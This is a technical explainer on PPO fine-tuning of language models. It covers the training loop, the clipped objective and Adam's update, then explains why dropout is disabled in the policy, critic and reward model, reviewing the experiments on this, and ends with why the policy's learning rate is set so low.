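# Optimizer settings, learning-rate schedules and disabled dropout in PPO fine-tuning of language models

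## How PPO updates a language model, and which settings govern the update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so it trains a model on scores for the model's own outputs rather than on examples to copy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, with scores derived from human judgments of text.

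A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities. PPO is usually the last of three stages, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on written example answers. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, PPO trains the SFT model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model.

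### The training loop

The policy is the language model under training. The critic, or value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come in the answer. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy and serves as a fixed point from which to measure drift. These models take part in one loop:

1. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, sampling each token at random according to its probabilities. This phase, and the data it produces, is the rollout.
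2. The reward model gives each finished answer a single score.
3. The software stores the log-probability of every generated token under the policy, along with its log-probability under the reference model and the critic's prediction at that position.
4. From the scores, log-probabilities and predictions, the software computes an advantage for each token: an estimate of how much better the answer turned out than the critic had predicted at that point.
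5. The optimizer changes the weights of the policy and the critic several times, using the same stored data.
6. The software discards the data, and the updated policy generates a new batch.

An optimizer step is one update to the model's weights. A minibatch is the part of the rollout used to compute the gradient for one step, and a PPO epoch is one pass through the rollout. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, gives the example of a batch of eight answers split into two minibatches per epoch, which makes eight optimizer steps over four epochs. Splitting each minibatch further to save memory adds no steps, because the software sums the gradients of the pieces before updating the weights.

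Ziegler and colleagues used four epochs per batch, with one minibatch per epoch. Their style tasks ran for two million answers in batches of 1,024, or about 7,800 optimizer steps.

### From scores to advantages

The score judges a whole answer, but PPO needs a reward at every token. The usual construction puts the score on the last token and a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model, on all of them. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is

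$$r_t = -\beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & t = T \\ 0 & t < T \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, $R$ the score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Hugging Face works through a three-token answer. The reference model's log-probabilities are −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690; after some training the policy's are −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. The differences are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. With a score of 0.4 and $\beta = 0.15$, the rewards come to about 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. The third token loses reward because the policy now favors it more than the reference model does, while the first two gain a little. (The post prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward drift. The minus sign in the formula of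 Ziegler and colleagues is the correct one.)

A single token can therefore increase the reward, but the penalty is never negative on average over the policy's own samples, because the expected difference is the KL divergence, which cannot be negative. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. But *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the penalty accumulates over tokens and so discourages long answers, which may stop a model from learning to reason at length. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many training programs for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

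The advantage comes from comparing rewards with the critic's predictions. Writing $V_t$ for the prediction before token $t$, with $V_{T+1} = 0$ after the last one, generalized advantage estimation computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\delta_j$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, so a reward at the end of the answer counts in full at the beginning. If $\lambda$ is also 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the reward the critic predicted. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the advantage depend more on the critic and less on the randomness of one sampled answer. In either case, an error in the critic directly affects the policy's training signal.

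The critic learns by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the return computed from the rollout. Some implementations give the critic its own network, as in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), where it starts as a copy of the reward model. Others, such as the PPO baseline in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), add a small output layer to the policy and train both on a weighted sum of the two losses. Only a separate critic can have a fully separate learning rate, because in a shared network the same weights serve both the policy and the critic.

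### The probability ratio and the clipped objective

After the first optimizer step the policy is no longer quite the one that generated the data. PPO keeps track of the change with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \exp\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

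in which $\theta$ stands for the current weights. The denominator is the policy at the latest rollout and not the reference model, a distinction that *Back to Basics* (2024) makes explicit. The ratio measures movement since the latest rollout, whereas the KL penalty measures movement since the start of the run.

PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{clip}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{clip}})\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

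where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the clip range by the nearest edge of that range. Take a token that had probability 0.10 at rollout and has 0.13 now, so that its ratio is 1.3, and let the range be 0.8 to 1.2. With an advantage of +2, the unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, a constant, and a constant has no gradient. The token has already become more likely by as much as PPO will reward. The same arithmetic covers the other combinations:

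| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient from this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers its probability |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises its probability |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |

Clipping removes the gradient only when the ratio is above the range and the advantage is positive, or when the ratio is below the range and the advantage is negative. If a token's probability has moved in the direction opposite to the one the advantage favors, the gradient remains and pushes it back. Training programs usually log the clip fraction, which is the share of tokens on which clipping takes effect, and the approximate KL, which estimates how far the policy has moved since the rollout.

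Clipping limits the incentive to move the policy, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses, but it does not keep the probability ratio within the clipping range. The probability of a token with zero gradient still changes when the gradients of other tokens update the weights they all share. In the first two epochs of a run with OpenAI's original code, Hugging Face recorded ratios from 0.740 to 1.227, which exceeds the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 at both ends.

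Clipping also has no effect on the first optimizer step after a rollout. The current and old policies are still identical, so every ratio is 1 and the objective reduces to the ordinary policy gradient. How far that step moves the policy depends only on the optimizer.

Clipping matters once the program reuses the data. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. The average score was 0.82 with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The negative average was due to very bad runs on one task. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, so these scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a language model, but the mechanism is the same.

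### How Adam turns a gradient into a step

Nearly all such training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which in addition shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined the update for each weight separately. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss at optimizer step $k$. Adam maintains a running mean of the gradient and one of its square, both starting at zero:

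$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_k^2$$

It corrects both for the start at zero and then moves the weight:

$$\hat{m}_k = \frac{m_k}{1-\beta_1^k}, \qquad \hat{v}_k = \frac{v_k}{1-\beta_2^k}, \qquad \theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}_k}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_k}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The moment decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly past gradients lose weight in the two means, and are unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty. Adam's $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and software libraries differ in exactly where they add it. Many papers also use $\epsilon$ for PPO's clip parameter, which is a separate setting.

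At the first step, Adam's bias-corrected means of the gradient and squared gradient are $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so the weight moves by $\alpha g_1/(|g_1|+\epsilon)$. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the size of this step is about $\alpha$, whether the gradient is 0.5 or 0.0005. At later steps, multiplying every gradient by a constant still scales the numerator and denominator together, so doubling the loss does not double the step. This cancellation fails when the gradient is no larger than $\epsilon$. A first gradient equal to $\epsilon$ moves the weight by only $\alpha/2$, and a much smaller one hardly moves it.

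Noise in the gradient also shrinks the step. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, the mean $\hat{m}$ stays near zero while $\hat{v}$ does not, so the weight moves much less than $\alpha$. Kingma and Ba considered this desirable because a gradient without a steady direction is weak evidence about which way to move. The first step is not reduced in this way, because noise cannot be estimated from a single gradient. A weight whose gradient becomes nonzero after a long period at zero can move by more than $\alpha$, up to $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times $\alpha$, which is about 3.2 times for decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999.

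What PPO cares about is the effect on token probabilities, and Adam does not control that directly. For a small step, the change in a token's log-probability is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

summed over all weights. Each $\Delta\theta_i$ is proportional to the learning rate, and so is the sum. The ratio is the exponential of that sum: if a first step takes some token's ratio to 1.03, the same step at ten times the learning rate would take it to about 1.34, past the edge of the range before clipping has had any chance to act.

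The remaining settings modify this update. Warmup raises the learning rate from near zero over the first optimizer steps; *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) describes it as a remedy for instability early in training. Decay lowers the rate later. The gradient norm, $\lVert g \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, is the length of the gradient vector over all weights. Gradient-norm clipping scales the whole gradient down before the Adam step if its norm exceeds a set limit. Dropout randomly zeroes some of a network's activations during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

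### Why settings from supervised fine-tuning do not simply carry over

SFT uses the same optimizer and often starts from the same weights, but its data do not depend on the model. After a bad step, the next minibatch still contains good answers, which pull the model back. In PPO, the damaged policy generates the next rollout. If its answers have become incoherent, the reward model receives only incoherent answers to score, and the run may have no good examples to recover from.

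The training target also changes during PPO, whereas an SFT example keeps the same correct next token throughout. The advantage depends on the critic, which is updated during training to predict the returns of a policy that is also changing. The same answer with the same score can therefore have a positive advantage early in the run and a negative one later, because the critic by then predicts a higher return.

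PPO's training signal is also noisier than that of SFT, which provides a correct token at every position. In the summarization runs of Huang and colleagues, answers had up to 53 tokens, and the reward model gave each answer a single score. Lambert attributes the high variance of policy gradients to estimating returns from a small set of randomly sampled answers. The critic reduces this variance, but only to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

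Finally, PPO compares a stored log-probability with a recomputed one, whereas SFT computes each log-probability only once. The comparison is meaningful only if any difference comes solely from a change in the weights. Training-inference mismatch breaks that condition. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fast software that generates answers and the software that computes gradients give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that this mismatch alone can destabilize a run. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found it closely tied to gradient noise and reported that lowering the learning rate at the right time suppresses it. Dropout also breaks the condition, because two passes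 through the same weights zero different activations, so the probability ratio departs from 1 before the optimizer has taken a step.

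## Turning dropout off in every model

Dropout acts on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. A dropout layer with rate $p$ draws a random mask, sets each activation $h_i$ to zero with probability $p$, and enlarges the others so that the average stays the same:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{m_i\,h_i}{1-p}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

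At a rate of 0.1, dropout sets about one activation in ten to zero and scales the rest up by 11%. The layer draws a new mask for every forward pass (one computation of the model's outputs from its inputs), so the same weights and text give slightly different token probabilities each time. When PPO compares a stored log-probability with a recomputed one, the difference reflects the masks as well as any change in the weights.

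### What random masks do to the probability ratio

Suppose the policy generates a token under one mask, $m$, and the training software recomputes its log-probability under another, $m'$, before any optimizer step. The weights $\theta$ are the same in both passes, and the logarithm of the probability ratio is

$$\log \rho_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, m') - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, m)$$

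Without dropout, the log-ratio is zero for every token before the first update. With dropout, it varies from token to token. The usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 corresponds to log-ratios between −0.223 and 0.182. If the log-ratios followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, for example, about 13% of tokens would fall below this range and 18% above it, so 31% would be outside it before the first update.

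Not all of these tokens lose their gradient, because clipping removes it only when the ratio has left the range in the direction that the advantage favors. If positive and negative advantages are equally common and unrelated to the masks, half of the 31% lose their gradient, or about 16% of all tokens. Both shares depend heavily on the size of the scatter:

| Standard deviation of the log-ratio | Tokens outside 0.8 to 1.2 | Tokens that lose their gradient |
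|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 34% |
| 1 | 84% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 46% |

Dropout can push almost every ratio out of range, but this would not leave PPO without a gradient. At a standard deviation of 2, only 8% of tokens remain in range. For the gradient to vanish, every token would have to be out of range, with a positive advantage wherever the ratio is high and a negative one wherever it is low. Dropout masks are random and unrelated to the advantage, so under these assumptions the share of tokens that lose their gradient approaches half but never exceeds it.

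The zero-mean assumption fits when both passes come after generation. If the first pass also generated the token, sampling favors tokens that the first mask happened to make likely, and the second pass tends to give them lower probability. The expected ratio is then exactly 1, so if the log-ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean is $-\sigma^2/2$. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation for ratios that scatter because the weights have changed since generation, and the same formulas apply here. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the shift in the mean hardly changes the total share of tokens that lose their gradient, but at larger values the share depends strongly on the sign of the advantage. Among positive-advantage tokens, it peaks at about 27% near $\sigma = 0.60$ and then declines. Among negative-advantage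 tokens, ordinary PPO clipping removes a growing share. At $\sigma = 2$, about 14% of positive-advantage tokens and 81% of negative-advantage tokens lose their gradient. The average is still just under half, but with very noisy masks the policy would learn mainly from its better answers and rarely from its worse ones.

Dropout also adds noise to the gradients of tokens that are not clipped. PPO multiplies each unclipped token's gradient by its ratio, so a token whose ratio is 1.3 by chance counts for 30% more than it should. Adam takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy, so part of this noise slows learning without causing a visible failure. Dropout also makes the logged clip fraction misleading, because a value of 16% normally indicates that the policy has changed substantially since the rollout, and here it has not changed.

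### Noise in the KL penalty, the critic and the reward model

At the start of a run, the policy and the reference model have identical weights, so the KL penalty should be zero on every token. With dropout on, a scatter of 0.2 in the difference between their log-probabilities and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.15 give each token a random reward with a standard deviation of 0.03. If these errors are independent, their sum over a 50-token answer has a standard deviation of about 0.21, which is about half the score of 0.4 in the earlier three-token example.

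Part of the error from dropout does not average out. When the policy generates text with dropout active and the reference model runs without it, the expected difference in log-probability is a true KL divergence between two slightly different networks, about $\sigma^2/2 = 0.02$ per token. Over fifty tokens this adds up to 1.0, which results in a KL penalty of 0.15 even if training has not moved the policy away from the reference model.

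Some programs also use the measured KL divergence to adjust $\beta$. In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues did this after each batch to hold the divergence at a target. Their controller computed the relative error from the target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and changed $\beta$ by a tenth of that fraction, or at most 2%. If dropout masks inflate the measured divergence, such a controller keeps raising $\beta$ and holds the policy closer to the reference model than intended.

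Dropout in the critic adds noise to the advantages used to train the policy. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both 1, the advantage is 0.1 too low if the dropout mask makes the critic's prediction 0.1 too high. Dropout in the reward model also adds noise to the advantages, because the same answer gets a different score each time, so the policy learns partly from random variation in the scores.

### How the practice became standard

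Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off for the policy and the reward model in 2019, and gave no reason. But for their supervised baselines, they tried several dropout rates and found that 0.1 worked best. Dropout therefore helped the same kind of model on the same summarization data when it was trained to copy fixed examples.

When Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's code in 2023, it also found the setting there and included "disable dropout" in its list of implementation details. Huang and colleagues gave a reason the following year in Hugging Face's summarization study. With dropout active, they wrote, token log-probabilities are not reproducible, which makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves PPO's ratios away from 1 in the first epoch. They also disabled dropout in supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, but only "for consistency". The weaker reason is appropriate because supervised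 fine-tuning never compares two passes through the same model.

*VinePPO* (2024), a study of how to assign credit to the steps of a model's reasoning, disabled dropout in all models during reinforcement learning to keep log-probabilities consistent between forward passes. It lists this among the implementation details that were most effective in its experiments. PyTorch's library for fine-tuning language models, torchtune, includes a function that sets the dropout probability to zero in every dropout layer it finds and prints a warning for each (*Source code for torchtune.training._model_util*).

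The arithmetic in those arguments is correct, but it does not measure how much harm dropout does in practice. The most thorough measurements come from simulated robots and video games.

### Experiments with dropout left on

Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, first tested untrained networks. They ran the same input through a network twice, with different dropout masks, and recorded the log-probability that the second pass gave to the first pass's most likely action. Without dropout, the value was −0.83. In a plain three-layer network, dropout of 0.1 lowered it only to −0.84. In a four-layer GPT, the type of network behind most language models, the same rate lowered it to −1.14. In the plain network, the value fell that far only at a rate of 0.75.

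A drop of 0.31 in log-probability corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, which is below the clip range before training starts. The figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the most probable action under one mask has little room to become more probable under another, whereas the probability of a randomly sampled action can rise or fall. The networks also output continuous motor commands, not tokens. Even so, the difference between the two networks is a reason not to judge dropout in a language model from experience with small plain networks.

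They then trained policies with PPO and with A2C, a simpler algorithm without clipping. With fresh masks at every pass, A2C scored close to zero at every dropout rate on three simulated robots (Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). PPO did better, presumably because clipping limits how much a stray ratio can contribute. The table gives PPO's score as a fraction of its score without dropout, averaged over three runs. "Fresh" means the update drew new masks, and "saved" means it reused the masks from the rollout.

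| Environment | Fresh, 0.1 | Fresh, 0.25 | Fresh, 0.5 | Saved, 0.1 | Saved, 0.25 | Saved, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hopper | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Walker2d | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Beamrider (Atari) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
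| Seaquest (Atari) | 1.13 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

A dropout rate of 0.1 lowered PPO's score by 39% on Half-Cheetah and by 73% on Walker2d. Reusing the masks recovered most of the lost score on both tasks. Since the dropout rate was the same with and without reuse, the harm came mainly from the disagreement between masks rather than from dropout itself.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because the two arms differ in early stopping as well as in their dropout masks. Many PPO programs stop updating on a rollout once the approximate KL passes a threshold, on the assumption that the policy has moved far enough. With fresh masks, the estimate was over the threshold immediately, so the program stopped before making any updates and the policy never learned. Hausknecht and Wagener therefore turned early stopping off for PPO with fresh masks and left it on, at a threshold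 of 0.01, for PPO with saved masks.

The threshold failed because normally distributed scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ produces an approximate KL of about $\sigma^2/2$ even when the weights are unchanged. A standard deviation of 0.2 gives 0.02, twice the threshold, and any standard deviation above 0.14 is enough to cross it. This is probably the most abrupt way dropout can harm a run, since the program reports no error and the reward stays flat.

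The same mechanism makes it harder to interpret the result that looks most relevant to language models. Hausknecht and Wagener trained small GPT policies, with four layers and a width of 64, to control Half-Cheetah. PPO learned at every dropout rate with saved masks, but never did better than random actions with fresh masks. However, the paper's table of settings lists the early-stopping threshold of 0.01 for both versions. If early stopping was active, the policies with fresh masks may have failed because it blocked their updates, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of noisy gradients.

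To rule out a fault in their own code, the two researchers also added dropout to three public reinforcement-learning libraries and trained on Half-Cheetah with each library's recommended settings. In Tianshou, all 16 PPO runs with dropout ended early with invalid numbers. In RLlib, two of six PPO runs became unstable. In Stable-Baselines3, every run finished, but PPO scored 21% lower on average with dropout than without it.

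PPO sometimes scored higher with dropout. On Hopper, PPO with fresh masks at 0.1 had a relative score of 1.08, but with a spread of 0.31 this is no evidence of a gain. On Seaquest it scored 1.13, but all the algorithms played Seaquest poorly because the settings had been tuned on Beamrider. The paper claims that PPO often benefits from dropout of 0.1 on Atari games, and attributes this to more varied actions, yet Seaquest is the only one of the three games where the relative score exceeds 1. In Stable-Baselines3, the average combines opposite results for two activation functions. With ReLU, PPO scored 1,830 and 2,463 at a rate of 0.1, compared with 1,232 and 1,277 without dropout. With tanh, dropout lowered the scores. Each of these Stable-Baselines3 scores comes from one run, so chance could explain the pattern.

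The best argument for keeping dropout is that it may improve generalization. As Hausknecht and Wagener recount, Cobbe and colleagues found in 2018 that PPO with dropout of 0.1 did slightly worse in its training environments and better in new ones. However, the study's code reuses dropout masks in some form, which is not mentioned in the paper. The result therefore supports dropout with saved masks, but not naive dropout.

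### Saving the masks

The remedy in these experiments has a short derivation. The idea is to treat the mask as part of what the policy chooses. The policy draws a mask $m$ from a fixed distribution and then a token under that mask, so the joint probability is

$$\pi_\theta(y_t, m \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(m)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, m)$$

The distribution $p(m)$ depends on the dropout rate and not on the weights. Taking the gradient of the logarithm therefore leaves

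$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t, m \mid x, y_{<t}) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, m)$$

The score depends only on the answer, so the advantage needs no correction. A gradient computed with the stored dropout mask is therefore an unbiased policy gradient for a policy that draws its masks at random. The mask's probability, $p(m)$, cancels from the numerator and denominator of PPO's ratio, and the ratio is 1 until the weights change.

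Another correct method needs no stored masks. The probability of an action under a policy with dropout is an average over all possible masks, and its gradient weights each mask by how likely it makes the action. Naive dropout samples fresh masks and weights them equally, which gives the gradient of a different quantity. Hausknecht and Wagener tried to estimate the correct weights by sampling masks, but on Half-Cheetah the estimate was so noisy that training was highly unstable even with 100 samples.

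Dropout masks for small networks take little memory to save, often less than the observations. A language model has many more activations per input. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has 36 layers with a width of 1,280 and two dropout layers per block on the main path, so one token needs about 92,000 mask bits, or 11.5 kilobytes. Their style tasks had 88 tokens per prompt and answer and 1,024 answers per batch, so the masks for one batch would take about a gigabyte. Masks on the attention weights would add to this, and their size grows with the square of the text's length.

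In *Dropout-GRPO*, Jung (2026) stores only the seed of the random-number generator, a few bytes per answer, instead of the dropout mask, and regenerates the mask from the seed during the update. If the weights are unchanged, the recomputed log-probabilities match the stored ones bit for bit. The method works only on the same hardware with the same version of PyTorch, and Jung ran it on a single GPU.

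That restriction is serious for current training systems, which usually generate answers with separate software. This software normally runs the model without dropout, so the rollout has no masks to save, and the update can match it only by leaving dropout off too. Using dropout in both places would require adding it to the generation software and making the two programs draw the same random numbers for the same activations, even though one produces a token at a time for a changing set of answers and the other processes whole sequences in fixed batches.

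Changing the denominator of the ratio can also hide the disagreement. If the trainer recomputes the old log-probabilities itself at the start of a batch, the ratio reflects only what changes within that batch, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows for other sources of mismatch. Using the same dropout mask in both of the trainer's passes would bring the ratio to exactly 1, but the trainer would still be computing gradients with dropout for answers that were generated without it.

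### What recent work on language models adds

No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared PPO with and without ordinary dropout on a language model that generates text. The same appears to be true of GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic and instead compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. The case for turning dropout off in language models therefore rests on the arithmetic above, experiments with other kinds of tasks, and the habits of experienced practitioners.

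Jung's study comes closest, and it deliberately uses dropout in a model that does its intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of written tokens. That reasoning is deterministic, so repeated attempts at a question give the same answer, every attempt's reward equals the group average, and GRPO has no signal to learn from. Jung gave each attempt its own dropout mask at a rate of 0.1, kept the mask fixed throughout the reasoning, and reused it during the update. With 32 attempts per question and 3,000 training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 27.29% to 29.01% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without dropout, it stayed at 27.29%.

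The arm without dropout could not have learned anything, so the comparison shows that the attempts need to vary. It has no bearing on ordinary PPO, where sampling tokens already makes them vary. The gain of 1.72 points is also small (the paper's discussion gives it as 2.03), it was calculated from the best checkpoint of each run, and the starting figure comes from a single seed. The same model scored 62.47% before it was converted to hidden-state reasoning. Jung also notes the drawback that the finished model runs without dropout, so it is not quite the policy that the training optimized.

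*SLPO* (2026) uses dropout of 0.1 to vary the hidden-state reasoning across eight attempts at a problem. It doesn't use PPO's clipping or a KL penalty, two of the calculations that dropout disturbs.

Turning dropout off seems to do little harm. Dropout guards against memorizing a fixed set of examples, and the policy has less opportunity to do that in PPO, which generates new answers for every batch. Results from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, suggest the same. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained on their data only once did better without dropout on predicting text, on grammar tests and on answering questions after fine-tuning. The case for dropout is strongest in supervised fine-tuning on a small data set, as the baselines of Ziegler and colleagues indicate. A model can be trained with dropout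 at that stage and without it in PPO.

### Where dropout hides

Whether a model has dropout to turn off depends mainly on its age. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2* sets GPT-2's dropout to 0.1 in three places: on the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), on the attention weights, and on the output of each block's sublayers. EasyDeL, another model library, has the same three defaults and a fourth for an optional output head. Anyone who trains GPT-2 without changing these values trains with dropout. Dropout is less common in newer models. According to Jung, large-scale pretraining often disables it altogether, and many modern implementations have few places to turn it on. The particular model's configuration file is still worth checking. verl, a library for reinforcement learning on language models, has an option for overriding a model's configuration,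 which its documentation describes as mainly a way to change dropout.

A zero in that file does not cover LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. LoRA has a dropout setting of its own. For a frozen weight matrix $W$ and an input $h$, the layer computes

$$W h + \frac{a}{r}\,B A\,\operatorname{dropout}(h)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the trainable matrices, $r$ is their rank and $a$ is a scaling constant. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model with PPO in this way, with $r = 16$, $a = 32$ and dropout of 0.05 on four matrices in each attention layer. The rate looks harmless, but the layer doubles the output of the trainable matrices, and the noise along with it.

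LoRA dropout is also hard to detect before the first optimizer step. $B$ is usually initialized to zero, so the added term is zero under every dropout mask and the first ratios are exactly 1. The noise appears once training makes $B$ nonzero, and it grows with $B$. If PPO continues from a LoRA adapter already trained by supervised fine-tuning, $B$ is nonzero and the noise is present from the start.

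Dropout should be checked in the critic and the reward model as well as in the policy. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model inherits its configuration, including any dropout, and the small output layer that predicts values can include dropout even when the language model has none. Libraries do not always treat the models alike. An error report in the Hugging Face forum thread *RewardTrainer Problem* shows that TRL, a widely used training library, disables dropout in the reward model only if a setting specifies it.

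PyTorch keeps a flag in every layer that sets it to training or evaluation mode. A dropout layer applies its mask only in training mode, and in evaluation mode it passes its input through unchanged, whatever its dropout rate. A published rate is therefore not enough to tell whether dropout was active. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), for example, lists a dropout rate of 0.1 as common to all its methods, including a PPO baseline modeled on Ziegler and colleagues, who used no dropout. That baseline could have run with or without active masks.

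The flag also leads to a common mistake. A program switches the policy to evaluation mode for generation, stores log-probabilities computed without dropout, and then switches to training mode for the update, so every recomputed log-probability contains dropout noise that the stored one lacks. The reference model typically stays in evaluation mode throughout, so dropout noise in the policy looks like drift from the reference model.

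Leaving the policy in evaluation mode during the update would remove the dropout masks, and the policy would still learn, because the mode does not control whether PyTorch computes gradients. However, this solution is fragile because many training loops switch the model back to training mode at every update, and some model libraries support gradient checkpointing, which saves memory, only in training mode. Setting every dropout rate to zero when the models are loaded works in either mode. The rates must also be zero in any LoRA adapters and value heads that the program adds afterwards, and in any attention code that reads its rate from the configuration without using a separate dropout layer. A function that changes only dropout layers, like the one in torchtune, will not change the rate in that attention code.

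## Choosing the policy's learning rate

For full fine-tuning, in which every weight is trainable, the policy's learning rate is usually close to 1e-6. SFT rates are often higher. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters at 1e-5 in SFT and 1e-6 in PPO.

### Why the rate is so low

Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate. At 1e-6, a weight of 0.01 changes by one part in 10,000. That sounds harmless, but a billion weights move at once, and their effects on a token's log-probability add up. For a first step at rate $\alpha$ in a model with $d$ weights,

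$$\left|\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\right| \;\lesssim\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t)}{\partial \theta_i}\right| \;\le\; \alpha \sqrt{d}\;\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) \rVert$$

Suppose $d$ is one billion and the token's gradient has length 1. The right-hand side is then 0.032 at a learning rate of 1e-6, so the step can raise the token's probability ratio to at most 1.03, compared with 1.37 at 1e-5. A token reaches this limit only if its gradient is spread evenly over all the weights and every weight moves in the direction that raises the token's probability, which won't happen in practice. But gradients can be much longer than 1, which raises the limit.

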